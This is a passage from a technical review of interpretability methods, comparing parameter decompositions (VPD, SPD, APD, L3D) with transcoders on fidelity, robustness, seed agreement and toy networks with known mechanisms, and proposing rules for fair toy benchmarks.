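The two methods also use different information to select their active parts. A transcoder's encoder uses only the current token's activations at its own layer. VPD's importance network takes input from every layer and from later tokens, so it could in principle select early subcomponents to suit the prediction the model is about to make. Training discourages this, because the output must stay correct when unselected subcomponents are added back at any strength. The test does not check for it, because it leaves the unselected subcomponents out.

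### Training the transcoders on the model's output

For the second comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders to minimize the KL divergence of the model's output. With several MLPs replaced at once, they had to decide what each transcoder should receive as input, and they used three protocols:

- **Clean input:** each transcoder receives the activations of the original model.
- **Error-propagating:** each transcoder receives activations that include the errors of the transcoders before it.
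- **Single-layer:** only one MLP is replaced at a time, and the results are averaged over the layers.

They trained per-layer transcoders under each protocol and then tested them under all three. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input transcoders | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating transcoders | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean input) |
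| Single-layer transcoders | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |
| VPD | – | 0.32 to 0.42 (all three protocols) |

With 16 active latents, the clean-input transcoders raised cross-entropy by about 0.23 when tested as trained, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Under the error-propagating protocol, the same kind of transcoder raised it by about 3, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell to about a twentieth of its original value. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. A researcher who used only one protocol could therefore have preferred the transcoders to VPD or rejected them, depending on which protocol it was.

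### Did the transcoders learn to compensate for errors?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together on the output learn to correct one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP. This explains why error-propagating transcoders do badly on clean input, where the errors they learned to correct are absent.

The failure of the clean-input transcoders has two possible explanations. Because they train jointly, a later transcoder could learn to correct an error that an earlier one predictably makes. These transcoders also never receive imperfect inputs during training, so they might fail on such inputs even if each imitated its MLP well.

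The single-layer transcoders help separate the two explanations. They too encounter unfamiliar inputs when all four are inserted, but each trained alone, so they could not have learned to rely on one another. They raised cross-entropy by less than 1, compared with about 3 for the clean-input transcoders. Unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to explain only part of the failure, and joint training probably explains much of the rest, which supports the paper's interpretation. A more direct test would measure how far each transcoder's output is from that of the MLP it replaces.

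This criticism doesn't apply to the transcoders in the first comparison, which were trained on each layer's own error, so training did not reward them for correcting one another. Those transcoders did worse than VPD on cross-entropy, but the ones that did better than VPD failed under a different protocol.

VPD's stability also comes partly from its training. Each step applies masks to a random selection of matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this covers situations resembling both the clean-input and the error-propagating protocols. Each transcoder was trained under only one protocol. A fairer control would train transcoders on a random mixture of the three protocols. If they were also stable, the difference would come from the varied training and not from decomposing weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also attribute VPD's stability to its keeping part of the MLP's own computation,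 whereas a transcoder substitutes a different function. The control would not affect this second reason.

Equal scores under all three protocols don't clearly indicate faithfulness, either. A perfect replacement would do no damage under any of them, but an imperfect one should normally do much less damage when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces four. VPD raised cross-entropy by at least 0.32 with one MLP replaced and by at most 0.42 with all four, so a single replacement did at least three quarters as much damage. VPD was also clearly worse in the single-layer test than the transcoders trained for that test. Surprisingly, keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised cross-entropy by just 0.23, less than with a single MLP replaced. The two evaluations may differ in some way other than the number of matrices.

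### VPD on its own ablation test

VPD's central claim is that one can remove its unimportant subcomponents in any combination. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a fresh adversary for longer and longer:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the divergence is well above the limit of 10.8 for a model that ignores the text. After 320 steps, it is more than halfway to the 67.2 that Bushnaq and colleagues report for setting every decomposed matrix to zero. All this damage comes from changing subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant or mostly unimportant.

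Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they don't know how much robustness to require. They suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations a researcher is likely to make. This standard is reasonable for a particular use, but it does not determine which step count in the table should qualify as a pass.

They report this test only for VPD, so we can't tell from it whether transcoders would do better or worse. A transcoder would pass the same test automatically, because a latent that is switched off contributes exactly zero and removing it changes nothing. Braun and colleagues (2025) explain that transcoders use a nonlinearity to filter out interference between overlapping parts, while parameter decomposition uses a judgement about causal influence. A closer equivalent for transcoders would let the adversary restore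 latents that BatchTopK had set to zero, up to the strength they had before they were zeroed.

The adversarial loss improved VPD's other scores. Bushnaq and colleagues trained an otherwise identical decomposition without this loss, and its cross-entropy was worse, especially when $r_c$ was small. When $r_c$ is small, little remains except the important subcomponents, which is close to the condition used in the comparison with transcoders.

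They also measured the squared error of the activations inside the model under VPD, which is similar to the transcoders' objective. Under random masks, the error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version of VPD trained partly on this error. VPD therefore keeps most of the internal activations fairly close to the original without training on them. But with the importances themselves as masks, the error was 0.85. All these figures are for VPD, so they do not show how it compares with transcoders on the transcoders' objective.

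### Feature splitting

As a transcoder's dictionary grows, several specialized latents may replace one general latent. In the extreme case, the dictionary would be a lookup table with one latent for each input. A weight decomposition could also become a lookup table if each input had its own component, which reproduced the right output for that input and was marked as important only there.

VPD's masks are meant to prevent this. Suppose a decomposition contains ten near-copies of one useful subcomponent, all at full strength, and marks only one as important on any given input. The output is right when the other nine are removed. But random masks restore those nine at half strength on average, so the ten copies contribute about 5.5 times as much as they should.

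The experimental results are consistent with this argument. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and the number in use hardly changed. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

They also looked for split parts directly, by counting how many parts of a small decomposition matched more than one part of a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. When capacity increased eightfold, 57.0 per cent of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of the parts in VPD.

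The second test probably exaggerates the difference. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD twice with different random seeds, the best matches between output directions averaged only 0.48, just below the threshold for a match. Many VPD subcomponents may therefore have had no match in the larger decomposition, let alone several. The pattern was similar at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, but the share of parts with exactly one match would make the result easier to interpret. The number of parts in use is better evidence because it doesn't depend on finding matches.

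### Agreement between training runs

If a method finds parts that really exist in the network, one might expect it to find them again when training starts from a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five seeds of each method and measured the agreement with mean max cosine similarity:

| Parts compared | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, layerwise error | 0.81 |
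| Cross-layer transcoders, layerwise error | 0.61 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

VPD is slightly more consistent between seeds than end-to-end transcoders and much less consistent than the usual layerwise ones. Whole subcomponents score lower than either direction alone because both directions have to match, but their score of 0.28 is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. Among transcoders, the loss affects consistency more than whether the design is per-layer or cross-layer, which fits the earlier finding that end-to-end SAEs are less consistent between seeds than local ones.

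Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these results. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so two runs could produce different decompositions that are both correct. Runs that share an objective can also produce the same errors because of that objective.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests that some of the agreement between training runs reflects real structure. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 latents had a close match in another run. About 7,600 of these also closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP, in both what they read and what they wrote, and the neurons do not depend on the transcoder's seed because they are part of the model. In transcoders with a million latents, about half of the latents that recurred across runs matched a neuron. Latents that do not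 match neurons tend to vary more between runs, so high average agreement does not show that every latent is reliable.

### Interpretability scores

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how easy the parts are to interpret. A language model receives several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. VPD scored about as well as layerwise transcoders and better than end-to-end ones.

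This result depends on counting a subcomponent as active only if its importance is above 0.1. With a threshold of 0, VPD's score was much lower. The stated reason for the higher threshold is that it barely affects fidelity, raising cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the L0 of 205 for the whole model counts every subcomponent with importance above 0. A fair comparison would use the same threshold for sparsity and interpretability, and test whether ignoring weak activations also improves the transcoders' scores.

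An outside test on larger models was much less favourable to VPD. *Weights Read and Write Features* introduces a rival method, ASPD, which uses one sparse code both to reconstruct activations and to select pieces of a weight matrix. The paper applies several methods to one matrix in each of three models, with an L0 of 32 and 2 billion training tokens. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62 on intruder detection, while VPD scored 0.20, no better than guessing. VPD's subcomponents were also more redundant. The sets of tokens on which two subcomponents were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

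The authors suspect that VPD gets too weak a training signal in deep models because part of that signal has to travel back from the final output. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD, which supports this explanation, though VPD still did worse than ASPD. The chance-level score could also mean that the training run failed. VPD has several sensitive settings, and its developers had tuned them for a four-layer model and for decomposing all the matrices together. The result shows that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but it does not rule out VPD working on them.

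### Mechanistic faithfulness

The dispute behind these scores is about whether a replacement is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it produces its outputs in the same way as the original. A replacement can closely match the original's outputs on ordinary text but compute them differently, in which case the two may differ on unusual inputs.

Olah (2025) presents a simple, preliminary example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original network computes the absolute value of each input number separately, and a transcoder normally learns to do the same. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that detects this input and outputs the whole answer at once. Using one latent instead of three makes the code sparser, but the original network still computes each absolute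 value separately for this input.

As an illustration, with numbers that are not from Olah's experiment, suppose the memorizing latent adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (1, 1, 0.5), it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the network gives (1, 1, 0.5).

The difference is already visible at the memorized input in the Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Each output in the original network depends only on its own input, while every output in the memorizing latent depends on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorizing latent disappeared. He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should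 leave out. VPD's adversary raises the same difficulty, and neither test has a known passing score.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied the Jacobian test to Gemma 3 4B. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as a full transcoder did. The transcoder latents that corresponded to neurons matched well, while the others matched less well. This supports the concern about transcoders, but it also suggests that VPD should be tested against the network's own neurons.

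A further problem with cross-layer transcoders is that their explanations can leave out steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps, and found that the transcoder could replace these steps with a sum of single-step computations. An early latent can write directly to later layers, so a transcoder can skip the intermediate step and still produce the right output with fewer active latents.

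Transcoders still capture some of the original computation. In the testbed that *Sparse Transformer* introduces, where the true features are known, transcoders' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for SAEs. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's objective, which requires it to reproduce what the MLP does. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that another replacement, MOLTs, which select from a set of linear transformations instead of single directions, replace MLPs more faithfully than transcoders do.

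### Does adding up to the weights guarantee faithfulness?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition is safer because its subcomponents sum to the original weights and run through the original nonlinearities. Any subset of them forms a network that the original architecture could have implemented. A transcoder has many more units than the MLP and can compute functions that the MLP cannot.

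In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a commentary on the earlier stochastic method, guydar doubts that requiring the pieces to sum to the model's weights is a strong constraint by itself, and notes that it depends on how one writes the weights. In Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, then multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1. Without the gates, the same weights define a simpler MLP. The real MLP already counts as a decomposition of this simpler one, with neurons as the pieces and gates as their importances, and the pieces add up without any training. VPD's other requirements, especially the masks, must therefore provide much of the constraint on its decompositions.

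The sum can also rule out a description that seems natural. Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and a weight matrix multiplies everything by 5. One might want a separate subcomponent for each feature, $5\,\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$, but the three overlap and add up to too much:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}5\,\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}\neq\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

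Shrinking each piece by a third corrects the sum, but then no piece is enough by itself for its own feature. The first would multiply its feature by only 3.33, and the other two would have to supply the rest. A transcoder could use three latents here because its nonlinearity can switch off the two unneeded ones.

One response is that the matrix contains a single mechanism, multiplication by 5, which should not be divided into three. No change to the matrix can stop it from scaling one feature without affecting how it scales the other two, because any two of the vectors determine the third. On this view, the transcoder describes the features that pass through the matrix and parameter decomposition describes what the matrix does to them, so the two methods would give different answers even if both worked perfectly.

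One advantage of describing the weights is that researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons so that the model favoured an "o" after the opening character. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples balanced making the change against preserving other predictions better than the manual edit did. With 10 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens, but more across the data as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so the result shows that such edits are possible but not how often they would work.

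## Toy networks with known mechanisms

Nobody has a list of a language model's true parts, so researchers train or build small networks whose mechanisms they believe they know, decompose them with each method, and check which method finds those mechanisms. The score compares the learned parts with the expected ones, so it doesn't have to resemble either method's training objective. However, the comparison depends on the list of expected parts being correct, and researchers later changed their minds about that list for one of the main test networks.

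The fullest example compares SPD with the first parameter decomposition method, which Braun and colleagues call Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD).

### How APD chooses its parts

APD splits a network's weights $\theta$ into components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ and trains them with three losses. The first trains the components to add up to $\theta$, and the second trains the few most important components on each input to reproduce the network's output. The third, the simplicity loss, pushes the active components towards low rank.

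To decide which components are important, APD uses gradient attribution. For a network with $d$ outputs $f_o$, the importance of component $c$ on input $x$ is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum estimates how much output $o$ would change without the component. It assumes that the slope at the current weights stays the same all the way to removal, which can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off. For example, suppose the output is $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and one component supplies all of $w=10$. The slope there is about 0.000045, so the estimated effect is about 0.00045. Removing the component would actually lower the output from nearly 1 to 0.5.

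APD keeps the components with the highest attributions in each batch, an average of $k$ per input. SPD replaces both the attributions and $k$ with learned importances and random masks. It also drops APD's simplicity loss, which sums powers of each active component's singular values (numbers that measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs). This loss falls when a component has lower rank, but also when its weights are smaller.

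### Five features in two dimensions

Both teams began with the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that compresses five features into two numbers and rebuilds them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. When only the third feature is present, setting the other four columns to zero should barely change the output. Braun and colleagues therefore expect five rank-one parts that add up to $W$, each with one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, cannot find these five parts because it returns at most two for a matrix with two rows.

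For this network, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares each column of $W$ with the same column of the best-matching part. The length ratio is the length of that part's column divided by the length of the column of $W$. If the column of $W$ is (1, 0) and the part's column is (0.9, 0), the cosine similarity is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

The table gives both scores for this network, for a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions, and for a variant of each with a hidden identity matrix.

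| Network | APD: MMCS | APD: length ratio | SPD: MMCS | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity | Failed, no score | Failed, no score | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity | No score | No score | 1.000 | 1.031 |

On the two original networks, APD's cosines correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees, so it found the directions almost as well as SPD did. The larger difference is in length, as expected from APD's simplicity loss.

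Neither score can detect a failure to separate the mechanisms. If a method returned the whole of $W$ as a single part, every column would match itself, and both scores would be a perfect 1. SPD cannot do this, because its parts have rank one and the five columns point in different directions, but APD could, because its parts can have any rank. Plots of the parts show that both methods did separate the mechanisms, with one column in each of the five main parts. The other 15 of SPD's 20 subcomponents are close to zero.

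### Adding a hidden identity matrix

The variant inserts an identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the compression and the rebuilding:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}I\,W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

Bushnaq and colleagues expected seven subcomponents, five for $W$ and two for $I$. The identity matrix $I$ has rank two, so it consists of at least two rank-one subcomponents, and the network requires both on almost every input. SPD found five subcomponents for $W$ and two for $I$. In the larger version, it found 40 and 10.

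The two pieces of $I$ have no single correct pair of directions, because any two perpendicular directions give pieces that add up to $I$. The MMCS in the table therefore covers only $W$. For $I$, the test is whether a method finds two pieces and whether they add up to $I$.

The expected answer also depends on the view that a linear map is one mechanism, however many features pass through it. The variant is therefore a reasonable way to compare APD with SPD, whose developers share that view. It would be a poor way to compare SPD with transcoders, because treating that answer as correct would decide the result in advance.

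### Who chose the networks and who tuned the loser

Three people wrote the SPD paper, and all of them had also worked on APD. This gives some protection against the common problem of a new method's developers running the old one without much care. APD's scores on the original networks come from its own paper, and its developers had a strong incentive at the time to get good results from it.

Braun and colleagues tuned APD heavily. For the five-feature network, they had to compute attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. They set $k$ to 0.211, although an average input contains 0.25 features, and they call training in this setting "very brittle". SPD needed less tuning, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, but it trained on four times as many examples (40,000 steps of 4,096 inputs, compared with 20,000 steps of 2,048).

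The evidence is weaker for the networks that only the SPD paper uses. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the identity variant themselves, along with a three-layer network that spreads each computation over several layers. They state that APD failed on the variant and struggled with more than two layers, but give no scores. A reader can't tell whether APD came close or how many settings they tried. SPD's own results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

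The SPD paper also leaves out the network whose mechanisms are known with the most certainty, which Braun and colleagues wrote by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. It has ten neurons for each function, usually spread over two layers. Because they set every weight themselves, they knew which function each one served. APD did badly on it. In a result they describe as "cherry-picked" from many runs, APD assigned most of the weights to the right function, but it put some in the wrong component and gave some components weights that the original network did not have. SPD's score on this network would have been informative because the correct decomposition is known.

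SPD also differs from APD in several ways, so its better scores do not show which change helped. On a two-layer network, Braun and colleagues found that restricting APD's components to rank one in each layer almost completely stopped it from spreading a single computation over several components. SPD also uses rank-one pieces, so including this restricted APD in the comparison would have separated their effect from that of learned importances and random masks.

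### Two answers for one matrix

The two methods gave conflicting answers on another network, which Braun and colleagues designed as a model of "compressed computation", meaning more computations than neurons. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each present 1 per cent of the time, and it learns to produce

$$y_i=x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each of them. A fixed random matrix places the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 entries, which carries the $x_i$ term to the output. One MLP with only 50 neurons has to supply the 100 ReLU functions. An obvious solution is to give one neuron each to 50 of the functions and ignore the rest. The trained network instead treated all 100 functions about equally, using several neurons for each, and reached a lower error.

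APD and SPD both split the MLP's input matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, into roughly one part for each function. SPD instead split it into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted as a single part of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer to expect. After seeing SPD's result, they concluded that the APD decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$ was incorrect and blamed a poor choice of $k$. Choosing $k$ was awkward because APD spread some functions over several components when $k$ was 1.28, slightly above the average of one input present at a time, but more components took on two functions each when $k$ was 1.

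Bushnaq and colleagues prefer SPD's answer because its parts mix functions less, match the original network's use of its neurons more closely and agree with a theory that was unpublished at the time. Most of these reasons suggest that SPD fits the network better, but they don't independently establish the true structure of $W_{\text{out}}$. SPD's answer also changed with the weight on its importance penalty, and at a high weight SPD, too, split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues reject that setting because the importances fell far below 1 and the output errors were high. This is a better argument because it doesn't assume the answer.

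The earlier argument about three features that share two dimensions also applies here, and it supports them. Suppose there are 100 rank-one pieces of $W_{\text{out}}$, one for each function, and each piece takes its function's pattern of neuron activity and produces some fraction of the output that $W_{\text{out}}$ would give. $W_{\text{out}}$ has 50 columns, one for each neuron. If the columns are independent and the pieces add up to the matrix, the 100 fractions must add up to 50, so an average piece supplies only half of its function's output. Rank-one pieces therefore cannot both add up to $W_{\text{out}}$ and each be sufficient for its own function. APD's components could have higher rank, so the argument doesn't fully rule out its answer. The calculation doesn't depend on either method's results, so doing it first would have given the test an expected answer.

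SPD's count of 100 for $W_{\text{in}}$ in the one-layer network needs to be checked against the multi-layer runs, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents and could not have found more. The two-layer run started with 400 and ended with 100, and the three-layer run started with 500 and ended with 102, one for each of its 102 inputs.

### An unintended term in the labels

Later experiments, supervised by one of APD's developers, cast doubt on the whole test. If $W_E$ is the matrix that places the inputs in the residual stream and $W_U$ the one that reads the outputs from it, the residual stream delivers $W_U W_E\mathbf{x}$ to the output. This is close to $\mathbf{x}$ but not equal to it, because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly. The MLP has to make up the difference, so its real task is

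$$\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{x})+M\mathbf{x},\qquad M=I-W_U W_E$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every input into every output, typically about 3 per cent. The network's advantage over simply ignoring half the functions depended on this mixing. Ignoring a function gives a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. With $M$ removed from the task, training no longer beat 0.083. Increasing $M$ gradually from zero lowered the error almost in proportion. When a network trained with $M$ was trained further without it, the error rose back to 0.083 or above.

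The network had apparently learned to exploit the mixing rather than compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space determined by $M$. Braun and colleagues had chosen the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that what the network was doing might differ from true computation in superposition.

These findings do not prove either decomposition wrong, and the 100 subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ may still correctly describe how the network reads its inputs. But the experimenters could not fully explain how the network works, so they had no established list of mechanisms to score APD and SPD against.

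A critic of the SPD demonstration added that the result for $W_{\text{in}}$ was almost inevitable. The 100 input directions are independent in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so 100 rank-one components can reproduce exactly what $W_{\text{in}}$ does to them, however the neurons are arranged. The critic considered the computation in $W_{\text{out}}$ more interesting, but SPD left that matrix as a single component. The critic also noted that $W_E$ stays fixed during training, whereas a real network can learn how its features overlap.

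One of SPD's developers replied that reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise. A network computing in superposition can often do little better than use $W_{\text{out}}$ as a single map for all the functions, and SPD should then not split it. But the developer agreed that the network was a worse testbed than the team had hoped.

Other researchers have since fixed the test by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. For example, one network might compute half the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, with an error of 1 on each, while another shares its neurons among all the functions and has an error of 0.75 on each. The first network has the lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.56), but the second has the lower average when the errors are raised to the fourth power (0.32 versus 0.5), so the new loss favours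 sharing neurons.

Under the new loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well without any mixing term. It represents each input by a code of five to seven neurons, and its output matrix approximately reverses the encoding. A network rebuilt from these codes and three numbers had a loss only 13 per cent higher than the original's. The researchers plan to use the original network to test decomposition methods, although some details of its weights remain unexplained. Their description does not specify whether the output matrix should count as one part or 100, which anyone comparing APD with SPD on this network would have to decide first.

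### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

A third objective avoids both APD's attributions and SPD's masks. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in the space of all weights that rebuild gradients. Their method, L3D, pairs each input with the output that the network gives for another, randomly chosen input, and measures the divergence between the two outputs. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of this divergence lists how much it would change with a small change in each weight. L3D then minimizes

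$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{g}-V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{g}\rVert_2}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert_2}$$

Here $V_{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly each learned direction contributes to the gradient, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest contributions, and $V_{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from them. The idea is that a weight direction the network does not use on an input should hardly appear in that input's gradient.

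Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy networks of increasing difficulty:

| Network | Expected parts | What L3D found | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | 5 | Directions nearly parallel to the true ones | 19% |
| Ten inputs multiplied by a known matrix, through five hidden units | 10 | One part per input, with the matrix entries recovered closely ($r^2=0.92$) | 6.4% |
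| Thirty inputs in six groups that occur together | 6, of rank 5 | One part per group | – |
| Squares of five inputs, through four hidden layers | 5 | One part per input | 32% |

L3D is trained to minimise the gradient error, but this error is a poor guide to whether the parts are right. A researcher who saw only the errors might have rejected L3D's decompositions of the five-feature network and the last network. In the last network, L3D found the expected parts despite an error of 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of that error to a setting they kept the same for every network, which allowed only half a part per input on average when there were five parts. They attribute the error in the five-feature network to interference between features that are present together.

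The expected answer may also be wrong for the network with grouped inputs. Each group contains five inputs, so Chrisman and colleagues expected parts of rank five, but parts of rank one represented the network nearly as well. Either L3D's objective is not sensitive to rank or the network learned a simpler solution than they expected, and an error curve cannot show which.

Adding L3D to the comparison of APD and SPD would require changing the scores. Its directions all have length 1, need not add up to the original weights, and can point the opposite way from the true mechanism. The length ratio therefore doesn't apply, and the comparison would have to use the absolute value of the cosine similarity. L3D is also not entirely independent of the other two methods, since Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on all three.

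### Building a known circuit into a transformer

Even when a transformer's task is simple, it can be unclear which parts to expect inside it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier copy of a marker token and predict the token that had followed it. The token after the marker must first collect information from the marker, and the final position must then find that token and copy its identity.

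SPD found one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices, at the expected positions. In the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, it found 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith suggest that telling 128 possible tokens apart takes more than one dimension. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, because the task determines the steps but not the number of subcomponents in each matrix. Christensen and Smith also note that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from removing parts and observing the effect.

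Researchers can make a network implement a circuit they have chosen. Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are known exactly, but most of the weights are zero and no features are in superposition, so the networks don't resemble trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains ordinary-looking transformers to follow a given circuit.

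The method builds on interchange interventions. The researchers run the transformer on one input but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation on another input. They make the same replacement at the matching step of the intended circuit, and train the transformer to match the circuit's output.

Replacing activations only inside the circuit is not enough, because components outside it can still affect the output. Suppose a component is assigned to compute $3x+2$ and does so correctly, but a second component adds $x$ and a third subtracts it. Replacing the assigned component's activation would always have the right effect, so ordinary training would not penalize the two extra components, even though each affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace activations outside the circuit and penalize the transformer if the output changes.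 After this stricter training, replacing activations outside the circuit had little effect, whereas it often had a large effect after ordinary training.

InterpBench contains 86 such transformers. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare circuit discovery methods, which identify the connections in a network that matter for a task. In earlier tests on circuits that people had worked out by hand, two of these methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, performed about equally well. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better ($p\approx 0.0004$). Tests can therefore miss a difference between methods when the correct circuit is uncertain.

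The way Gupta and colleagues built the networks may have contributed to this result. ACDC removes connections and measures the effect, whereas subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which they found were very small in their transformers, possibly because training continued until the transformers matched the circuit perfectly. One gradient-based method still did about as well as ACDC despite the small gradients. Small gradients could also skew a comparison of decomposition methods on these networks. APD and L3D both depend on gradients at the original weights, while SPD tests the effect of removing parts more directly, so SPD might have an advantage that it would not have in a naturally trained network.

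Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. Small gradients weaken this argument because they could make a method fail for a reason specific to these networks. The circuits may also not be completely accurate. Some components outside the circuit affected the output when the team set them to zero instead of exchanging their activations, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

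Each transformer in InterpBench performs one small task, and its known parts are whole attention heads and MLPs. These are much larger than a latent or a subcomponent, so InterpBench does not yet provide ground truth for decomposition methods. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features. They suggest training circuits into smaller subspaces, and several circuits into each network, which would make it possible to test decomposition methods.

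### Rules for a fair toy test

Researchers should build the network so that the expected answer is known, and write that answer down before running any method. It has to include the number of parts in each matrix and which differences do not matter, such as the choice of directions within the identity matrix. Training a network on a task and then interpreting it is riskier, because the network may solve the task in an unexpected way, as the compressed computation network did. If a decomposition gives a surprising result, changing the expected answer may be justified, but that network can no longer count as a success for the method that prompted the change.

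The scores should penalize merged, missing and surplus parts as well as wrong directions. This is easy to check by scoring some deliberately bad decompositions, including one that treats the whole network as a single part. MMCS and the length ratio would both fail.

Supporters of each method should propose some of the networks and tune their own method, with the same limits on data and the number of settings tried. Every method should then run on every network, and the report should include the scores for failures. For APD and SPD, this would mean publishing APD's scores on the identity variant and running SPD on the hand-written trigonometric network.

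The test suite should also include networks that break each method's assumptions. A network whose outputs have levelled off would test APD and L3D, since gradients there can miss important parts. A network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the output, would test SPD. SPD's loss would be lower if it marked only one circuit as important, so it would tend to miss the other. All forms of parameter decomposition assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. They regard it as an empirical question whether real networks satisfy this assumption, so the suite should include some that don't, to show how the methods behave when it fails.

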